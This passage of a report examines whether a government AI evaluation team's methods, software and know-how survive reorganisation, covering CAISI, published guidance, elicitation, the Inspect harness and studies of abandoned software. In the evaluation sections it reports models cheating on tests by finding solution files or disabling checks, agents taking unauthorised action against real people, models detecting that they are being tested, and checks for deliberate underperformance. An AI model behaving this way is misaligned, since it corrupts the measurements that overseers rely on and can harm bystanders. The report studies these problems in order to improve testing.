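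The loan is temporary money, so a team can use it to buy computing time, but hiring permanent evaluators with it is risky.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information on the October plan, under which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. CAISI also had its present name by October. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* had earlier reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

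It is unclear how much of the plan the administration has carried out. The Information did not name the three officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press only that CAISI's connection to the White House was informal and that its officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will tone down or change CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. They have some grounds for this, because in 2026 White House officials had already removed one director and stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Cairncross, who helped give that order, would now supervise CAISI's senior staff.

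Supporters think CAISI could gain influence, and perhaps money. It lacked influence in June, when the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others with access to the president had more influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash within this group, between Bessent and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Britain offers a partial precedent, since UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

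So far the critics have the better evidence. The interference they worry about has already happened, whereas CAISI's regular allocation was still $10 million in November. The evidence could shift if the White House finds more money for CAISI or lets it publish assessments of American models.

The team's knowledge is a separate issue from its independence. Senior officials at CAISI deal with developers and other agencies, and they know which staff can answer a question. If the three keep working with the evaluators every day, a new reporting line need not cause much loss of knowledge. If they move to other White House work, the evaluators will lose some of the transactional knowledge that Sims describes in weapons laboratories, even though nobody has left the government.

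### Has the team been dissolved?

The government has not closed CAISI or merged it into another body, and it was still part of NIST in late November. Congress may still move it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, but it also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some members of the House have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. The experience of ERS and NIFA shows that such a move can lead to a loss of tacit knowledge if experienced staff decide not to follow.

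A mass departure is harder to rule out without staff figures. The July assessments and Christiano's presence make one unlikely before that summer. The evidence since then is weaker, because writing guidance takes fewer people than testing a new model in a week.

Reassignment is the closest form, but it applies to only three people, and they may not have moved. The change in CAISI's work may matter more. CAISI's home page now limits its lead role in national security testing to "unclassified evaluations", and the June order gives the classified cyber tests to others. CAISI already works with the NSA and CISA through its taskforce, and Reuters reported that it has a part in the government's plan for testing models before release. But if other agencies take over most of the testing of the strongest American models, CAISI's evaluators will get less practice at it, which is how Lockheed's workers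 lost skill without leaving the company.

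## How much of an AI evaluation method can be written down?

If CAISI's evaluators get less practice at testing the strongest American models, CAISI will have to rely more on the guidance they have written to preserve what they know. CAISI and its foreign counterparts have published a good deal of guidance since 2025. It explains some steps of an evaluation in detail, such as dividing up the test questions, but gives much less help with others, such as deciding what a surprising result means.

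### The published guidance

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer marks. CAISI released it in January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating models with American AI companies, so it is partly an attempt to write down what the team had learned. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

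In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. CAISI founded the network in 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The guide builds on AI 800-2, and its advice on elicitation draws on a protocol that UK AISI published in July 2025.

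The guide is for people who use tests built by others. It does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps its users, though it refers readers to other documents on some of these. It therefore excludes much of the work that CAISI and UK AISI are best known for, including simulated attacks on computer networks.

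CAISI covered one of the missing subjects in its November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers usually assign people at random to work with the model or with something like an internet search. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

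Writers of guidance on uplift have more to borrow than most, because other fields have run and documented randomised trials for decades. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes its framework from established practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. But evaluators cannot study the real task the way a medical trial studies the actual disease, because they cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. They have to choose a harmless task that is difficult in the same ways, which takes someone who knows the dangerous one. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems throughout the study process. Standard libraries of tasks were among the solutions starting to appear, and they would let a new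 team reuse some of the choices earlier evaluators had made.

### From a worry to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a claim to test, for example that a model could help a beginner break into a company's computer systems. The network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and explain why the chosen tasks measure it. But NIST observes that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

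A form with the right headings would help, but it would not show whether a claim is worth testing. A government mostly wants to know about threats that have not happened yet, so someone has to judge what real attackers find difficult and whether a model could remove the difficulty. NIST has tried to turn more of this work into a procedure, and in August 2026 it published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests instead of relying on standard ones. An organisation that follows it still has to supply its own knowledge of the subject.

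Building the tasks involves a similar mix. Written guidance can cover how many tasks to include, how varied they should be and why the answers should stay secret. It can also define the measure exactly. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests AI models, proposed a widely used measure called the "time horizon" (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). This is the time that people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

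Anyone with the paper could calculate a time horizon from a set of results. But to get the results, METR's researchers had to collect or write suitable tasks, including 66 new short ones, and time people with relevant expertise doing them. A successor would have to do the same whenever it needed harder tasks, and would have to guess how hard to make them before the models they were meant to test existed.

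### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation depends heavily on skill, yet some of the most exact written advice is about elicitation. Under UK AISI's protocol, as the network summarises it, evaluators divide the test questions into three separate sets. They use perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves, try prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They must not look at the final set while adjusting the prompts, because they might tailor the prompts to those questions and inflate the score. The network says that getting this wrong is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

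Dividing the tasks this way works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions. A team with 40 difficult tasks might use 3 to explore, 28 to adjust its prompts and 9 for the final score, so each of those 9 would be worth 11 percentage points. A simulated company network cannot be divided, since it is in effect one long task. The recommended percentages are meant only as a rule of thumb. Evaluators with few tasks have to decide for themselves how much they can learn by practising on an older simulated network before they run the real test.

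The network also asks evaluators to record every change they make to the prompts or settings, why they made it and what effect it had. A complete record would be very useful to a successor because it would include failed attempts, which published reports tend to omit. But it would cover only the last model. The successor would still have to decide what to try on the next one, and when to stop looking for a better prompt and conclude that the model cannot do the task.

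Software can take over some of this. Evaluators can have a language model rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that score best. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others, so a new team no longer needs experience to decide how many repetitions are enough. But if bad prompts make the model perform poorly, more repetitions will only measure that poor performance more precisely.

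The computing budget can matter as much as the prompts. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) an AI agent may use on a task. UK AISI found that raising this limit changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. One of its estimates of progress in cyber skills assumed 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, while UK AISI let some models use up to 100 million on a simulated network. A protocol can state the limit, but whoever sets it has to estimate what a real attacker would be willing to spend.

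### Checking that the test works

Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI used in late 2026, shows how much judgement can go into checking a test. UK AISI had been building harder networks since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier one called The Last Ones. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs.

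The evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. They had also made a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than intended. UK AISI disclosed the error along with the results.

A checklist could prevent some errors like this by having someone compare the model's permissions with the design before each run. Once the error has happened, the evaluators have to work out whether it affected the result, and then repeat the runs, discard them or publish them with a warning. If the network has a planned route, they can compare the model's actions with that route. Zero Energy had no planned route, so they would have to follow each attack through the transcript and judge whether it would have worked from the intended starting point.

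The older model's failure is somewhat reassuring. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access alone was not enough to break in. But it would still be unclear how much harder the test would have been for the newer models without that access.

Errors of this sort can raise a score, whereas poor elicitation lowers it. AI evaluators therefore cannot simply trust their highest result, which the physicists who measured sapphire usually could. A successor team that gets a higher score than the old team may have better prompts or a worse test.

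Models also raise their scores by cheating. They may look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable the check that would have failed them. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The network advises isolating the test environment, turning off internet access where it is not essential, and using a language model to scan the transcripts for cheating.

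In a hacking test, however, cheating can look much like skill. If the test is meant to measure one particular technique, a model that gets in by a route the designers overlooked has spoiled it. But in Zero Energy the designers wanted to see whether models could find such routes. Evaluators therefore have to understand what each test is for before they can classify what the model did.

Deciding whether a test needs internet access also takes judgement. In 2026 UK AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It gave the models internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. During the tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI published an account of the incident, and on 1 October it described how it had tightened the security of its evaluations and said that some of the work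 remained. Because this danger is now written down, other testers can read about it instead of discovering it for themselves.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators find many of these problems by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The network advises them to concentrate on runs that failed or looked odd and to sort the failures into categories to find patterns. A newcomer can learn from this advice where to look, but not how to tell a model that misunderstood the instructions from one that quietly refused to follow them. The network also admits that it has no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

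Large evaluations produce more transcripts than anyone can read, so teams increasingly use language models to search them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Anyone could copy the checklist, but it is useful only if the developer answers it.

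As AI tools improve, they could reduce the amount of skill that leaves with the staff. But the network recommends that evaluators compare the tools' findings with human judgements on a representative sample, so someone still has to read transcripts well, and often enough to notice when a tool is wrong. A team that relied on its tools for a year or two without making this comparison could lose the skill even if nobody left.

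Some checks are missing from the guidance because nobody knows how to do them, just as the role of the impurity in Fogbank could not have gone into the manual because the people making it did not know about it. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in its test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite some countermeasures. Evaluators can report when a model writes that it thinks it is in a test, but the network points out that a model may notice without writing so. Measuring this is still an open research problem.

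### From marks to a conclusion

Multiple-choice answers can be marked mechanically, but open-ended ones are harder to mark because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Evaluators often use another language model to mark them. The network recommends giving that model detailed marking criteria and comparing its marks with those of people. Writing the criteria requires someone who knows the subject well enough to foresee which unusual answers deserve credit.

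Even a finished answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. When the key was wrong, a model that was rightly confident in its answer looked overconfident. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks they had checked, nearly every model's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

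The team then has to combine the marks into a score. Suppose an AI agent has a 70 per cent chance of completing a task on each try, and the team lets it try five times.

| How the team counts success | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 70% |
| Success in at least one of the five | 99.8% |
| Success in most of the five | 84% |
| Success in all five | 17% |

These are all correct descriptions of the same agent, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. The network tells evaluators to choose a method that suits what they are measuring and report which one they used. A successor that inherited the scores without that note could easily compare figures from different methods.

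Statistics is probably the easiest part of the work to hand over, because any trained statistician can learn it from published papers. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By a standard calculation, this result is plausible for a model whose true success rate is anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. CAISI has published statistical guidance, AI 800-3, in which NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a more precise way to estimate such uncertainty.

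How to explain what the score means for public safety is much harder to teach from a document. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reached a mixed verdict. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

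These results are compatible, because the tests involve different kinds of hacking. An official who saw only Irregular's top category would think little had changed, while one who saw only the Zero Energy result might think any company network was now open to attack. To advise a minister properly, someone has to know what the tests contain and leave out. UK AISI has noted that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive software found in well-protected real networks, and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms.

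A rise from 14 to 63 per cent also does not mean that a model is four and a half times as capable. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI benchmarks, argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a large change in the real world or to hardly any. An evaluator who has watched both models at work can add some of the missing detail.

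### Would another team get the same score?

One could apply Collins's laser test to AI evaluation by giving a competent team only an institute's documents and seeing whether it could reproduce the institute's scores. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The nearest equivalents are the joint model tests that government institutes have run.

UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later, before their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise in which the international institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, to improve methods for testing agents. The institutes' network has since met, including in Seoul in July 2026, to agree on good practice and list open questions.

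This cooperation probably helps preserve what any one institute knows, because other people learn its methods. But it is only weak evidence that documents are enough, since institutes that test together can ask each other questions. When the American and British institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024, they planned to exchange experts as well as research and access to models, so they evidently did not expect to learn everything from each other's papers.

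One obstacle to the experiment is that even the same team, following the same instructions, can get different results. For their comment on the draft of AI 800-2, the Princeton University researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, trying each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions. Agents that coped well with real technical faults could still fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers thought the problem was more widespread than the draft suggested, but they called their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

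Other causes of a different score are harder to see. The network warns that a model's answers vary even when the tester sets its adjustable randomness to zero. Companies that host the same model may also run different versions of it, such as compressed ones, and some are noticeably less capable. A successor that got a lower score than the old team would have to work out whether the cause was chance, wording, hosting, budget or its own inexperience.

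Good records narrow this down. The network recommends keeping complete logs and recording the exact version of the model and the code, the name of the host and all the settings. It also suggests comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating any large difference. This is a sensible check for a new team running a public benchmark. On a secret government test, the team would have only the old team's scores to compare with, and might not have access to the same version of the model.

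A new team would also be short of time and money. The network expects many outside testers to have limited resources, but says it is still an open question which practices they should prioritize. Experienced evaluators have to make this choice whenever they receive a model a week before its release. They may not always choose correctly, but they know which shortcuts caused problems last time.

### How quickly the methods age

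On 20 November 2026 METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Before 2024 they had been growing about threefold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay on an earlier METR update.

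Growth like this soon makes the tests too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's original estimate mostly took people eight hours or less. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At the current rate, a model would go from one hour to eight in about 11 months, leaving METR few tasks hard enough to measure it. By November 2026, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

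Replacing the tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people do every task to measure how long people need would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

Estimates of the speed of AI progress also go out of date. In November 2025 UK AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months. Three months later its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and by May 2026 newer models had exceeded that trend as well.

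Tests in other subjects, such as tests of how well a model advises a biologist, may go out of date more slowly than METR's rate implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models more effectively.

All this weakens the case for making a great effort to preserve a team's detailed know-how. The best prompts for a 2025 model are little use on a 2027 model, and nobody needs to remember the quirks of a test that every new model passes. A government that dissolved its team and started another two years later would lose less useful knowledge than one would expect from the old staff's years of experience.

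But written methods also go out of date, and someone has to revise them. CAISI is accepting comments on SP 2400-801 for 90 days. If METR's rate holds, time horizons will have grown by nearly 80 per cent before the comment period closes. Somebody at CAISI then has to decide which comments still apply and what has changed. If the team has gone, the draft may stay on the website as the official advice for years.

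Some parts of a method last much longer than others. The rule about keeping some questions for the final score, the advice on records and most of the statistics should apply to almost any model, but individual tasks, prompts and computing budgets may need replacing within months. People also have to recognise when a test has stopped working and know how to build a better one. METR's staff did this in 2026 when they removed flawed tasks and added longer ones, and UK AISI's did it when they built harder networks after a model completed The Last Ones. These skills improve with each new model a team tests, and they are the hardest to write down because the next problem is usually unfamiliar.

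How much a government should worry therefore depends on when it will next need an evaluation. Much of the old know-how will lose its value within several years, but a government that needs to test a model next month needs people who have recently revised a test. CAISI seems to have kept in practice for at least some weeks after its July assessments, since NIST lists a news item from the centre about GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

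A gap between teams would also make it harder to track progress over time. When evaluators replace a test, they can run the same models on the old and new versions and compare the scores, as UK AISI was doing with its two simulated networks when the incident occurred. A successor team can make that comparison only if it can still run the old test.

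## Can others use the software, tests and records a team leaves behind?

To run the old tests, a successor team has to take over the old software. Software seldom stays useful for long without changes, and a test harness needs them whenever developers release a model that works in a new way. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic argument about why newcomers have difficulty changing software they didn't write.

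### When does a program die?

Naur argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that code and documentation are by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why it is the way it is. They can also see how best to change the program when people need something new from it.

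Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The first group provided the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases the second group overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but these programmers' additions had made it useless.

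In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur thought that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

The compiler story supports a weaker conclusion. The second group did finish its compiler, and the features it overlooked were in the documentation. At least part of the theory was therefore on paper, and the readers failed to absorb it. For the stronger claim, Naur relied on an argument close to Polanyi's about recognising faces. Programmers have to recognise when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thought no set of rules could capture this.

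### Open-source projects that lost their main developers

Open-source software allows a larger test, because anyone can read the code and see who wrote it. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, to put the project in serious trouble. To do this, they identified each file's main authors and looked for the smallest group that covered at least half the files.

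A developer counted as gone if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project lost its core team when all its core developers had gone, and survived if at least one new person later met the same definition of a core developer.

More than half the projects depended on a single person. In 315 projects (16 per cent), the whole core team left, and 128 of these projects (41 per cent) survived. One new developer was usually enough to keep a project going, and most of the surviving projects found new developers within a year.

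In 52 per cent of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left, so they probably had some of the theory. Another 41 per cent recovered entirely through newcomers. This counts against the claim that rebuilding the theory is "strictly impossible", although some of the newcomers could consult minor contributors who had stayed.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. The most common motive, given by 17, was that they used the software themselves. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped. The main difficulties were lack of time and getting permission to change the official copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

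The 41 per cent survival figure is probably too high. The study doesn't count a project as abandoned if its only developer leaves and nobody contributes afterwards, because that developer's last contribution is also the project's last. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues repeated the study in *Myth* (2024) with 36,464 projects, many much less popular. About 90 per cent had lost their core team at least once, and only 27 per cent of those had attracted a new core developer.

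Scientific software resembles evaluation tools more closely, since specialists write it for a small number of users. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, examined 750 scientific projects that had shown new activity after an earlier study classed them as abandoned. The typical period of inactivity was three months for projects that recovered lastingly, six months for those that recovered and then declined, and nine months for those that never really recovered. In 48 projects a new contributor took over after a gap. Of these, 21 per cent recovered lastingly and 58 per cent later declined. Shorter gaps may not have caused the lasting recoveries, because a project with many users is likely to attract help sooner and to keep it.

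These studies measure whether somebody continued the work, not whether they understood it. A government can also pay people to take over code that no volunteer would take on. But the findings suggest that inherited software is more likely to be maintained if it already has outside users, and if the new team starts within months.

### Inspect

The harness UK AISI built does well by that standard. UK AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024 under the name Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

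Many other evaluators now rely on Inspect. According to UK AISI, the testing group Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on Inspect, and contributes code in return. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes add-ons that create sandboxes, isolated environments where an AI agent can run code without reaching other systems. UK AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt these add-ons.

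Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, but a few people do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, has an undated count of the code changes each person had proposed. Two accounts that appear to belong to Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, had proposed 655, another developer 345, and the next most active person 75. The published package listed only two maintainers. Work was still going on when UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) came out on 26 September 2026.

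Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, so some of the knowledge behind Inspect is already outside the British government. If UK AISI closed, METR and others would still need the software every day, and some of their staff know the code well enough to change it, so the program would stay alive in Naur's sense. If CAISI closed, Inspect would hardly be affected, and a new American team could hire people who already knew how to use it.

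The ready-made tests need upkeep too. On the Manifund fundraising page *Inspect Evals*, the project's maintainers name CAISI among their users and say that evaluators would otherwise have to use unmaintained research code from many separate projects. They were asking for money, but the studies of abandoned projects support their claim.

To use a harness, evaluators also need computers to host models, a safe place to run untrusted code, and a system for controlling and auditing their use of companies' models. UK AISI acknowledged in June 2026 that teams rarely document this work and that each one develops it from scratch. It published an Engineering Playbook describing its own arrangements, with links to the code it could release. The guide should save a new team much of the design work, but someone still has to build the system and keep it running.

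### Tests that only their builders can run

Evaluators cannot publish everything. If test questions and answers reach the internet, developers may train models on them, even by accident, and high scores will no longer be evidence of ability. A detailed copy of a simulated company network could let developers train a model on the attack the network is meant to test. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning how a test works, and Inspect is likely to survive because outsiders know how it works.

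The table shows what a successor to a closed team could expect. It is based on how these tools work, because nobody seems to have studied an evaluation team that closed.

| What the team leaves | Who else can use it | What a successor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source harness | Anyone | Somebody to connect it to new models and to the agency's own computers |
| Published tests | Anyone | A check on whether models have already seen the answers |
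| A secret set of questions | Whoever has the files and permission to open them | The answer key, the old scores and the reasons for past changes |
| A simulated network | The builders, and any partner they have taught | The machines themselves, their settings, a list of known faults and practice in running them |

A secret set of test questions is relatively easy to inherit because it is essentially a file. A competent team with the same testing software could probably run it within days, but they might not know which questions the old team had stopped trusting.

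A simulated network may consist of dozens of virtual machines, with accounts, passwords and software arranged to resemble a real company's. A successor has to start the machines in the right state. Even the builders can get this wrong, as UK AISI did when it gave models too much access to the Zero Energy network. A newcomer who did not know the intended state might never notice such an error. It is unclear whether CAISI could have run the network in the joint test of Kimi K3 without British help.

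### Can AI agents take over the code?

Naur assumed that only people could hold a program's theory. AI coding agents can now read an unfamiliar program, change it and test the result, and researchers disagree about what this means for his argument. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, notes that the model behind an agent learns nothing permanent from a session. On Naur's view, then, the programmer still has to hold the whole theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues from the same fact that the theory has to be kept outside the agents, preferably in the code, where people can inspect it and machines can check it.

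Coding agents seem to form some picture of a program while they work on it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) examined the internal activity of models as they edited code and found that it revealed properties of the current program and of later versions the agent had not yet written. This is evidence that agents grasp the code, but not that they understand the reasons behind it.

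If documents contained the theory, an agent should be able to rebuild a program from them, and this has worked on a small scale. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), Claude Code built a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes an experiment in which Thomas Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and tests. All three versions passed all 37 checks. But the records were 805 lines long, more than three times the length of the code, and few teams document their work so thoroughly.

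The results were worse with whole libraries. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries. It always received a statement of the library's purpose, a list of the parts the tests would check for, and 30 per cent of the tests. In half the runs it also received requirements and an architecture description, which language models had worked out from the original code. The extra documents made the new libraries' structure more like that of the originals, but the share of hidden tests they passed rose only from 33.7 to 35.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. The agent used a small model and often ran out of steps, so a stronger model might have made better use of the documents.

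A successor would normally have the old code as well. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code rewrite 12 features of a business system that had been in use for over twenty years. It worked in a modern language, without human help along the way. Each rewrite took about five minutes on average. The rewrites matched 92 per cent of the original behaviour for simple features, but only 47 per cent for complex ones.

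Alves could measure what the new program was missing, having maintained the old system and listed 331 rules and database operations from its code beforehand. After a team is dissolved, there may be nobody who can make such a list. In that case, the new program would still run, but its users would discover the missing rules one at a time.

Since the missing rules were in the old code, a better agent could have found them. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so losses of this kind will probably shrink. Better models will help much less with knowledge that is in neither the code nor the records. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes old business systems with behaviour that their designers never intended but that has become part of the product. An agent can see this behaviour but cannot tell from the code alone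 whether anyone relies on it. Treude gives the example of a safeguard that programmers added after a failure and never documented or tested. If an agent rebuilds the program from the documents, it will leave the safeguard out, and the new version will still pass every test.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to build on their own earlier changes. This was mainly because those changes had broken things that used to work, rather than because the code had become harder to maintain. Software can also deteriorate when people maintain it, as Naur's compiler did over ten years.

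The people responsible for software may understand it less as AI agents do more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a small website, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot but having to write the code themselves. Those who used the agent understood their code less well, but did about as well as the others when they later had to extend it without the agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that professional developers knowingly accept working code before they can explain it, and that some then leave the repairs to agents too.

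Overall, the 2026 evidence weakens Naur's practical conclusion more than the reasoning behind it. With agents, reviving a dead program takes much less work than it used to, and writing a new one, as Naur advised, takes even less. An agent could probably get an inherited harness working in an afternoon. It might also work out from the logs that one practice machine starts late and spoils the scores. But it could not find out why the old team dropped two tasks last spring if nobody had written down the reason.

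### Three products that outlived their teams

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology until September 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. It had published about 750 reports, which Princeton University still keeps online. The staff wrote them for politicians rather than colleagues, so later readers have been able to use them without help. But Congress could no longer ask the office to update a report or explain how an old one applied to a new bill. Congress eventually turned to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for more of this work, and GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

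CAISI's published assessments would survive in the same way, but they would go out of date much faster. A 1990 report on an energy technology may still be informative ten years later, whereas an assessment of an AI model is mainly of historical interest once people stop using the model.

Direct File, a free service for filing federal tax returns online, left behind working software. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched it as a pilot in 2024, and the government discontinued it before the 2026 filing season (Code for America, 2026). By then the IRS had published most of the code. It did so after the administration had announced the closure but while some of the team were still there. According to Accounting Today's *IRS releases source code for Direct File*, the agency was already considering publishing the code when a 2024 law, the SHARE IT Act, required it. In *Direct File is open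 source*, a former technical lead writing as alexthemark credits the remaining staff with writing new policies and getting the release through the bureaucracy.

Anyone can now download the code, but the code alone is not enough to run a tax service. According to the IRS's *Direct File* page, the agency left out sensitive material and removed or rewrote some functions. Anyone who wants to submit returns also has to become an approved provider. Tax law keeps changing, so the rules in the code go out of date. In June 2025 volunteers started a project, *Maintaining Direct File's Fact Graph* (2025), to keep the rules accurate. The Fact Graph is the part of the program that represents the tax code in a form computers can use.

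The team had also built tools that made its knowledge easier to see. Economic Security Project's *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* describes one that displayed the program's rules so that tax experts who were not engineers could check them. Cunha's *Exploring IRS Direct File using the All Screens page* covers another, which began as a small side project and became the place where the team checked what the product told taxpayers. Nobody outside the team had seen this second tool before the release. A successor can now run it, which is probably more useful than a description of the same screens.

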